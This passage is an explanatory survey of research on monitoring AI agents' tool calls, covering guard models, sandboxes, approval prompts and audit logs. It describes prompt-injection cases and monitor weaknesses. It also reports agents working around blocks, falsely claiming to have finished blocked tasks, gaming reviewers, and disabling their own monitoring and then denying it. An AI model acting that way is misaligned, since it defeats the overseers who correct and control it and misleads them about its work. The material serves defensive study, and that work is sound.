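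In one study, researchers found that guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. They tested this with 180 pairs of transcripts that differed only in the schema of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent passes a password to a tool. The safe version names the tool's arguments `username` and `password`, and the unsafe version names them `u` and `p`, with no description of either. Three guard models' verdicts were no better than chance at identifying the unsafe version, but probes inside the same models were right up to 94% of the time. The researchers did not rerun the calls, so "unsafe" here means a hazardous schema, not an observed leak.

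They then tested TACIT on six benchmarks with 9,487 labelled transcripts, covering prompt injection, privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and harmful requests. The scores below are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, out of 100. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Monitor | All six benchmarks in TACIT's training | Tested benchmark left out of TACIT's training |
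|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, single probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |

Most of TACIT's lead disappears when it has not trained on the benchmark, which is the more realistic test for a company with its own tools and data. Ordinary training on the same transcripts was also nearly as effective. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it scored 84.2 on the first test. TACIT's clearer advantage is speed. Because it doesn't have to write an answer, it took 40 milliseconds per transcript, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard. Jiao and Anderson did not compare TACIT with general-purpose models used as judges.

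### Predicting harm before it occurs

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can recognise preparation for harm. It contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical sequences from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Each unethical sequence stops before the first openly unethical step. In one, the agent publishes criteria for PhD admissions, revises their weights and discusses how well applicants fit the faculty. Each step looks legitimate, but together they set up the process to favour candidates chosen in advance.

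Human annotators achieved an F1 score of 0.907 after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3. The table compares some of the monitors.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 0.796 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 0.588 |
| Qwen3Guard models | 0.175–0.261 |

A monitor that flagged every sequence would score 0.667, because half of them are unethical. Two of the smallest models scored almost exactly that. GPT-5-mini also generated the sequences, so its score is hard to interpret.

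Reasoning made the Qwen models worse on average. When they missed an unethical sequence, their reasoning usually deferred to formal procedure or judged each step separately. Monitors also did worse when they saw fewer of the steps.

The researchers then estimated how the monitors would perform if 8% of sequences were unethical, a rate taken from studies of malicious user requests. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 30.8% of unethical sequences. Gemma3-27B missed 13.9%, but about two-thirds of its alarms were false. All the sequences were synthetic and had only 5 to 10 steps, so the scores may not apply to an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

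### Changing the next action

A harmful request can also arrive in pieces, spread over several messages that each look harmless. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, tried to make the agent itself respond to the combined request. Their system, ReDiR, works in three steps:

1. During training, the agent's model sees a harmful task with its goal stated openly, and the researchers collect its safe responses.
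2. They train a small add-on to produce the same safe behaviour when the goal is spread over several messages.
3. In use, the add-on reads the history before every action and condenses it into eight internal vectors, which the model takes into account when it writes the next call.

The researchers used 365 harmful tasks in nine tool environments and trained ReDiR on 55 tasks from one environment, a file system. They compared it with ToolShield, which tests tools in advance and gives the agent written lessons, and MAGE, which keeps a separate memory of safety evidence and judges each pending action. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the 295 tasks from the other eight environments.

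| Agent's model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 51.9 | 25.4 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0 | 26.1 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4 | 49.2 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, while MAGE refused five. With only 50 tasks tested, ReDiR could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 6%. ReDiR made each action 16% to 24% slower and needed about 3 megabytes of extra memory, compared with more than 8 gigabytes for MAGE.

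The results were weaker on AgentDojo, where the attack comes from planted text rather than from the user. For Qwen3.5-9B, ReDiR reduced successful attacks from 20.7% to 13.1%. MAGE reduced them to 1.2%, but the agent then completed 69.1% of harmless tasks instead of 83.5%. ReDiR also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service can't add it. Because ReDiR works inside the model, it doesn't produce a separate verdict to log or review.

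### Acting too early or too late

A monitor that runs during a session needs a way to determine when there is enough evidence to intervene. Jiao and Anderson examined this by giving TACIT two unsafe transcripts one step at a time. In one, a user asks for a note about a budget, and the note contains a planted request to email a week of search history to an outside address. TACIT's score was 0.31 after the user's request and rose to 0.98 when the agent searched for the note. The monitor could therefore have stopped the agent before it sent the email.

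In the other transcript, a patient asks the agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without getting approval. TACIT's score was already 0.81 after the patient's message, before the agent had acted, so a monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the agent because of the request alone. Similar requests appear in transcripts where the agent refuses, so an early alarm can stop an agent that was about to behave well.

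Waiting for more evidence has the opposite risk, because a verdict on the finished transcript comes after the email has been sent. Ordinary accuracy scores count an alarm the same whether it comes before or after the email. StepShield, a benchmark described in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, therefore also scores how early a monitor detects harm. A monitor can also require stronger evidence early in a session than later, an approach Jiao and colleagues tried on models' reasoning.

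The best time to act depends on the kind of harm. In the invoice example, the monitor can safely wait until the agent asks to send the file, because nothing has left before then and all the evidence is available. In the copied database example, there is no such safe point to wait for. If the limit is 50 lookups, the agent may already have 50 records it shouldn't have when the monitor stops it. A lower limit would expose fewer records but interrupt more legitimate work.

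### Long sessions

Rereading the history before every call takes a lot of computation in long sessions. If each call and its result add 1,000 tokens, a session of 500 calls contains 500,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads everything processes about 125 million in total. Caching the text it has already processed can reduce the computation considerably.

Some monitors save time by checking less. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a prompt injection monitor that takes around 10 seconds per check. It recommends running the monitor only before high-risk actions and, in long sessions, examining only a fixed number of recent outside sources. TACIT reads at most 16,384 tokens and drops the middle of anything longer. Either limit could remove the step where the agent copied the invoice rows, and the later email would then look harmless. A running count or a record of each file's sources avoids this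 problem without rereading the transcript. Hossain and colleagues' monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check and made no extra language model calls.

False alarms also accumulate. If errors are independent, auto mode's published false-positive rate of 0.4% per call gives a session of 100 harmless calls a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, and a session of 500 an 87% chance. Judging the session once avoids this, but one mistake can then discard hours of work. Having a person check everything doesn't scale well either, because human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel (Vorwerck 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

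### Handovers to subagents

Agents often divide long tasks among subagents, separate agents that each handle one part. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code works in its own context and returns only a summary. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* adds that Claude Code often starts subagents without being asked.

Delegation to a subagent can make an unauthorised action look authorised. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of ticket 4182, and the support agent tells a subagent to export every customer with a disputed charge. In the subagent's context, that instruction appears where a user's message would normally be. A reviewer that sees only this context would conclude that the user had asked for the export.

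Anthropic's auto mode therefore uses its classifier to compare the delegated task with what the user asked for before the subagent starts, and the classifier can refuse the task. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full action history, because text the subagent read may have hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, it passes the results on with a warning. The warning can stop the main agent from relying on bad results, but it can't recall data that the subagent has already sent. The classifier also checks the subagent's calls as they happen.

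Reviewing each subagent separately can still miss harm spread across many of them. If 50 subagents each look up 100 customers, no single history shows all 5,000 lookups. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in shared their work through messages, so one transcript showed only part of the attack. For the support agent, the company could count lookups at the customer database under the account of the employee who started the task, so that the total includes every subagent's calls.

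## Calls whose text does not show their effect

Counting lookups works because each call names the customer it looks up. Shell commands are often less informative. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. `make clean` runs the steps listed under "clean" in the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, these steps delete only the `build/` folder in one workspace, but delete the source code and the project's history in another. Nobody can tell from the command alone which will happen, because it is the same in both workspaces.

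A command's text may not show its effect, because the command can start scripts and programs stored elsewhere. File edits have less of this problem, because the call contains the new text. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They attributed 52 partly to filters that checked a command's wording instead of its effect, and 31 partly to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. The agents often didn't detect the effect either. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These reports, like the incidents that companies publish, can't reliably show how often such misuse happens.

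### Inaccurate tool descriptions

A tool's description can also hide an effect, because the model chooses the tool and fills in its arguments without seeing the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code on 2,214 servers written in Python. Of 19,200 tools, 1,907 (9.93%) did not match their descriptions, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool.

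About three-quarters of the mismatches concerned the tool's main function. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. The rest were undeclared side effects, which are harder to notice because the tool still does its job. One tool was described as converting PDFs locally, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service, and the call would have contained only a file path. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. Unlike the deliberate copying in postmark-mcp, many mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as a developer changing the code and forgetting to update the description.

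Shi and colleagues found the mismatches by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether each description agreed with the code, and then whether it conflicted with the code. A third query settled disagreements between the two answers. In a sample of 400 tools that people checked, 96% of the flagged tools were real mismatches, and the method found 97% of all mismatches. But half the tools in the sample had been flagged, a much larger share than in the full collection. If the unflagged tools in the sample are typical, the method found about 83% of the mismatches in the full collection, and about 13% of tools with a description have a mismatch.

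In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose analysing a tool's code in advance for effects such as file writes and network connections, then limiting each call with its own sandbox. In one test, a file-writing tool also reported its use to an outside server. A single sandbox with fixed rules allowed this report, but the combined approach blocked it. The evaluation covered only three scenarios. The approach requires the tool's developer to add the sandboxes and depends on access to the code, which the provider of a remote tool may not give.

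### Running the command before deciding

Caper, the system introduced in *Shall We Approve?*, observes a shell command's effects before a reviewer model decides whether to keep them:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses what happened into a short report, which lists changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.
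4. The reviewer model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow the command.
5. If it does, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, so the reviewer judges the actual changes and not a rehearsal.

In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the script that did the update.

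### Results on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first consists of 682 tasks from SABER, in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, from Zhong and colleagues' tasks. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which the tool the user asks for also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

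The comparison included three guard models and CARE, which relies mainly on fixed rules. It also included YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues that shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent's model was GLM-5.3-Flash throughout. All figures are percentages, and the SABER rates exclude tasks on which any of these systems had no final verdict.

| System | SABER: harmful outcome | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harmful outcome | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
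|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
| Auto mode, substitute classifier | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
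| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

The auto mode row used GPT-5.6 Luna in place of the Claude model that normally serves as the classifier, so it does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The next row is a fairer test of Caper's method because it kept Claude Code and both models but replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper's procedure. The improvement is very large on YoloFS-Ext but less certain on SABER, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (12.2–18.0% and 7.8–12.7%).

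YoloFS also does better in practice than its row suggests. It normally asks the user before the agent opens unfamiliar files, and keeps changes provisional until the user accepts them. The comparison left out those prompts and scored the changes before users reviewed them, so some of the 35.3% is damage a user could still have rejected. In Zhong and colleagues' own test, Claude Code undid the hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But relying on the agent to notice damage is risky. In the comparison, the agent undid nothing in 36 of the dangerous runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

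The researchers revised SABER's scoring after finding that it counted some harmless commands as harmful. Caper also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% to 23.4% for the six existing systems.

Caper was more disruptive than its rate of blocking one safe twin in 102 suggests, because that rate counts only the command that runs the requested tool. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of tasks, and agents safely completed fewer tasks than they did without approval. SABER has no safe twins, so nobody can say how many of those blocks were unnecessary.

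### Seeing effects and predicting them

When the researchers removed the report of effects to test its contribution, the same reviewer let harm occur in 17.6% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks and blocked 61.8% of their safe twins. It often failed to distinguish harmful commands from safe ones.

In another test, a model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it used. Harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with observed effects, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The advantage of running a command was therefore that the reviewer could clear more of the harmless ones. This was clearest for compiled programs, whose code the model could not read. With predicted effects, the reviewer blocked every safe twin of this kind.

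A good report doesn't make up for a weak reviewer. When the reviewer was a less capable model, adding the report reduced the share of safe twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but raised the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Harm occurred in 1.0% of dangerous tasks when the reviewer saw only the command and the report, and in 7.8% when it also saw the request and the conversation. This result may not hold elsewhere, because the harm in YoloFS-Ext is always to a file that the request gives no reason to damage. If a user might want a file deleted, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for.

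The reviewer's decision takes a median of 3.2 seconds, and Caper's sandbox adds about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. The tests ran each task once per system and included no attacker who adapted to Caper.

### Effects that cannot be rolled back

Caper can restore the files in its container but can't recall anything sent outside it. If it ran the support agent's `send_email` call with the network on, Dana would have the message before the reviewer decided. With the network off, the report would show an attempt to reach the mail server, which would add little to what the reviewer could already read in `to` and `body`.

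*Shall We Approve?* suggests routing outgoing traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. This could reveal that a tool on the user's own computer had added a second recipient, but not what a remote service does with a request, because the service's code runs on someone else's machine. The reviewer would also see only a trial run, since the real request would still have to be sent afterwards.

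This limitation affects a growing share of agents' work. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which tools that directly change an external environment rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Some of these changes can be undone, but a trial run in a container can't undo changes it makes to other people's systems.

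### What sandboxes and network limits add

A sandbox can stop a build script from contacting an outside server without anyone having read the script.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured how much protection such limits provide. They gave six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, 23 tasks with attacks planted in project files, tools and other material. All six agents ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers switched protections on and off one at a time and recorded the percentages of the attacker's goals and the user's requirements that the agent fulfilled, which the table shows. Each protection had its own tasks, so the rows do not rank the protections.

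| Protection | Attacker's goals: off | On | User's requirements: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1 | 0.8 | 90.9 | 66.4 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3 | 0.8 | 69.8 | 35.8 |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0 | 46.9 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1 | 50.0 | 99.2 | 97.7 |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7 | 1.3 | 94.6 | 99.8 |

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack, but agents also failed to meet 162 additional requirements, 161 of which involved a network connection. In one task, the agent had to download a software package whose installation also sent data to the attacker. Isolation prevented both the download and the data transfer.

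Limits on file locations had very different effects on the four agents in that comparison, so the average describes none of them. The limits reduced successful attacks from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but made no difference in Claude Code and almost none in Qwen Code. A company therefore can't assume that a setting protects the same things in every product, and it may have to switch the setting on. Across 40 coding agents, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had a particular security mechanism, and the mechanism was off by default in 109 of them.

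Restricting which directories the agent can change would not help in the first example, because the source code is in the same workspace as the build files. A sandbox that lets the agent edit the project would usually also let `make clean` delete the source code.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much strict limits hinder agents, but not whether the limits stop attacks. They ran 12 models on 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only 205 approved domains, could write only to a few folders and had no administrator rights. They could still read files everywhere, so preventing them from leaking a secret would have depended on the network limit.

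Every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, 16.0%, and its success rate fell by 18.0 points. Part of the drop in success rates was unavoidable because the policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

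Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. Most of the additional failures were timeouts, and most of the rest were wrong solutions. In two tasks the researchers ran 100 times each under the strictest policy, the median cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a tool from source when it couldn't install it normally.

Before deploying an agent, a company can estimate much of the drop in success rate that a strict policy would cause. Davidovich and colleagues first ran each task's known solution under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

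## Blocking, asking a person and keeping records

A sandbox can stop an action without telling the agent what to do instead, and the agents in Davidovich and colleagues' tests often responded by building workarounds. A monitor that flags a tool call has more options. Suppose it finds the billing team's note about possible refund abuse in the support agent's email to Dana. The company could respond in four ways:

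| Response | What it prevents | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the call and let it run | Nothing at the time, though someone may limit the damage later | Some of an investigator's time |
| Block the call and let the agent continue | This email | A retry, or part of the task left undone |
| Hold the call and ask a person | This email, if the person notices the note | A delay and some of the person's attention |
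| Stop the session | This email and anything the agent would have done next | All the unfinished work |

Logging alone would not stop the note from reaching Dana, but it is a good way to test a new rule. Before enforcing the rule, the company can count the harmless calls it would have stopped. In the GAP benchmark, Cartagena and Teixeira found that silent logging did not noticeably change what models attempted.

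Stopping the session is usually too drastic a response to a single flag. Anthropic reports that auto mode refused at least once in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll software company. A rule that ended a session at the first refusal would have cut all of those sessions short.

Blocking is worthwhile on average if:

```
harmful calls blocked × harm each would do
    > harmless calls blocked × cost of each block
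```

A reviewer that blocks nine harmful calls and 40 harmless ones passes this test if a harmful call does more than about 4.4 times as much damage as a mistaken block. A leaked billing note is easily that much worse than a mistaken block that makes the agent retry once.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

An agent that receives only an error may treat it as a technical fault and look for another route. In the near miss at Anthropic, Claude turned to a public code-sharing site after an ordinary upload to an internal drive failed. When Auto mode and Codex block an action, they therefore return the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. For the email to Dana, the reason might be that the body contains an internal note. The agent could then remove the note and send the rest.

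Telling an agent why a call was denied also has a drawback, because an agent determined to get a particular result learns what to change. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for Codex's attempts to game its reviewer, and cite this risk as a reason to stop a run after repeated denials.

After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode normally hands control to the user. Anthropic explains that if the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

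Random false alarms would rarely reach either limit. At auto mode's published false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before 20 were mistakenly refused. A session that reaches the limit much sooner probably has a specific problem, such as an agent repeatedly trying to do something it shouldn't or a classifier treating one of the company's own servers as external.

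The limits are not strict enough to make up for an unreliable reviewer. If a reviewer misses 17% of harmful calls and its errors are independent, at least one harmful call would get through 43% of the time in three attempts and 98% of the time in 20. These figures are likely too high because real errors are probably not independent. A reviewer that recognises a dangerous command once will usually recognise it again.

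### Blocking without deterrence

GAP also tested whether blocking forbidden calls discourages models from attempting them. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs that had no policy layer with runs in which a policy layer blocked forbidden calls. The share of runs with attempted forbidden calls did not differ significantly between the two groups for any of the six models, and the largest difference was 4.5 percentage points. With about 252 runs in each group, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points.

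The design made deterrence very hard to observe. The models had no information about the blocking until the policy layer denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. The result shows that blocking without warning doesn't prevent a model's first attempt. A model might still make fewer attempts after a refusal, or if its prompt described the rules in advance.

Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its final message. The share fell by between 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM. Some of this reduction came from redaction, because the policy layer also removed personal data from tool results. GLM's rate averaged 57% across the unmonitored, logged and blocked runs, which implies that it was still around 36% with blocking on.

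Cartagena and Teixeira also noticed that models responded differently to a denial, though they have not yet measured this. Some models stopped, some tried other tools, and a few reported completing a task that the policy layer had blocked. The application should tell the user about a block directly, because the agent's final message may not mention it.

### When the checker itself fails

A checker can crash, run out of time or receive a call it can't fully read. The company must then choose between failing closed (refusing the call) and failing open (letting it run). Aegis, the scanner that Yuan and colleagues built, is closer to failing closed because it marks calls it can't fully scan as suspicious.

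Failing closed is sensible for `send_email`, because delaying an email does less harm than sending one that leaks data. But an outage in the checker then stops the agents that depend on it, and even a working checker can hold up harmless tasks, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor did. A company could reasonably fail open for a few kinds of calls, such as searches of public documentation, provided the arguments go only to its own systems.

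The agent should also be told whether the checker refused the call or failed. According to OpenAI, Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Without this distinction, an agent might abandon a safe action, and anyone counting denials in the log would overestimate how often the checker found a problem.

When Aegis holds a tool call for a person to approve, it pauses the agent completely and waits up to five minutes. If a company runs agents overnight, the request may go unanswered in that time, and treating silence as approval would defeat the purpose of asking.

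Aegis can't check calls that bypass its software, so calls to a tool connected in some other way would never appear in its records. This is the worst kind of failure because it produces no error. The company could discover it by comparing the number of messages its mail server sent for the agent with the number of `send_email` calls the monitor approved.

### How well people review calls

Asking a person for approval is a useful safeguard only if that person reads the request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when there is something substantial to decide.

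To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

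| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

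The breakdown also suggests that adding an inattentive person to auto mode would achieve very little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%.

The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the 13.6%. But the testers may not have behaved like people protecting their own work, because the projects were artificial and they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study doesn't measure whether someone becomes more careful after catching one. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the planted prompt was random. If it wasn't, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through them quickly from the start.

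Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked during the study. Even so, the gap is probably too wide for these limitations to explain fully. The study is good evidence that routine prompts offer weak protection, but it is much weaker evidence about an engineer examining one change to a live database.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. However, users chose their own mode, and some may approve each action manually because their work is riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

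### Saving people for the important calls

Anthropic advises having people review high-stakes changes. This makes sense because a person may know things that no reviewer model can see, such as that a colleague is moving the database. Automating routine approvals leaves more time for these reviews. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

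Showing fewer prompts will not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each prompt also has to include the information a person needs to decide, such as the exact arguments and earlier events that helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. A prompt that shows only the tool name, `send_email`, would not help anyone notice the billing note. A better one would show the recipient, the full message with the note highlighted, and the note's source.

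The question also has to go to the right person. The employee who asked for the summary can confirm which Dana should receive it, but only the billing team should decide whether to tell her about its suspicions.

Companies can decide in advance which calls always need a person. According to Anthropic, an "ask" rule in Claude Code prevents the software from approving a particular tool automatically in any mode, and a "deny" rule blocks the tool in every mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all the code he writes but switches back to approving each action when Claude reviews other teams' code for him. Engineers there also use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

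### What a record needs to contain

Suppose no check caught the billing note, and Dana complains about the email a month later. The company has to find out exactly what the agent sent, how the note got into the message, who started the task and why the checks allowed it.

An ordinary application log may not contain enough information to answer these questions. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report that logs at Datadog, a monitoring company, could capture an agent's final call without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. They recommend linking the original request to the tool calls, policy decisions and later effects, and recording the person and the agent as separate identities. Otherwise, if the support agent uses an employee's login, the employee will appear in the mail server's log as the person who wrote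 to Dana. Datadog sells software for this kind of monitoring, but the advice applies to any product.

Even a complete log of the model's messages and calls can miss a leak. Datadog's researchers examined a malicious add-on for Claude Code that sent a GitHub token to an attacker while the software was still preparing the text for the model. The model later refused to run the add-on, but the attacker already had the token. A log of the model's activity would have shown the refusal but not the leak. Finding the leak would also have required a record of the commands and network connections on the machine.

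A useful record of the support agent's call might look like this:

```json
{
  "started_by": "employee-118",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "request": "Email the customer a summary of ticket 4182",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments_ref": "restricted-store/55102",
  "sources": ["customer complaint", "billing note"],
  "decision": "allowed",
  "decided_by": "reviewer model, policy version 7",
  "result": "sent"
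}
```

The list of sources shows an investigator that the billing note influenced the message, and the policy version shows which rules applied at the time. To see the message itself, the investigator has to open the restricted store.

OpenAI keeps similar records of its own Codex coding agents. OpenAI (2026) explains that ordinary security logs can show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. Codex can also log the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and network requests that the proxy allowed or denied. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alarm, another AI agent reads these logs and helps OpenAI's security team decide whether the cause was normal behaviour, an honest mistake or something more serious.

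### Logs that contain the secrets

A complete log of arguments also contains the data that the monitoring is supposed to protect. If the monitor blocks an email containing the billing note, Dana never sees the note, but anyone with access to the log can. The risk grows if the company sends its logs to an outside service, because that service then receives the data too.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, leaves tool arguments out by default. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which was still in development, recommends recording a tool's name but makes its arguments and results opt-in, warning that they may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry has since moved these definitions to a separate repository, and its *Gen AI* page, which points there, repeats the warning.

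The default settings protect Dana's privacy but make her complaint almost impossible to investigate. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the contents of messages elsewhere and putting only a reference in the log. Engineers can then use the log to find slow or failing tools, while a smaller group has access to the contents.

Passwords and keys need stricter treatment, because anyone who reads one can use it. The company can log a keyed hash of each one instead, like those used for exact matching. If a key later appears on a public website, an investigator can still check whether the agent sent it. This wouldn't work for the billing note, because the investigator has to read the email to recognise a paraphrase.

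If these records contain identifiable personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to keep that data only as long as its purpose requires. But the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A customer support agent would not ordinarily count as high-risk, so its owner would have to decide how long to keep its records and justify that choice.

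Six months can be too short a time to keep records. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6's January intrusion only in August, so a company that deleted everything after six months could have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it. As a compromise, a company could delete the arguments of routine calls early and keep those of flagged calls longer, but this could also have lost the evidence in the Opus 4.6 case, because nobody had flagged the intrusion at the time.

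### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its monitor can remove both the check and the evidence, even without a hostile motive. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, which is one reason they gave the decision to a separate reviewer. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

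Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof must therefore cover the logs too. Auto mode's default rules forbid attempts to disable logging, but the classifier that applies them can miss some. Limits outside the agent's control are more dependable. OpenAI sets some of Codex's restrictions centrally, so even the employee using Codex can't override them. The company can also export the logs to a central system, where an agent working on the employee's computer doesn't need write access.

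Aegis makes later changes to its log detectable. It signs each record and links it to the one before:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256(record(n) + hash(n − 1))
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits record 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored with record 41. Someone who controlled the log and its signing keys could rebuild the whole chain, so the company should keep the keys and a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach.

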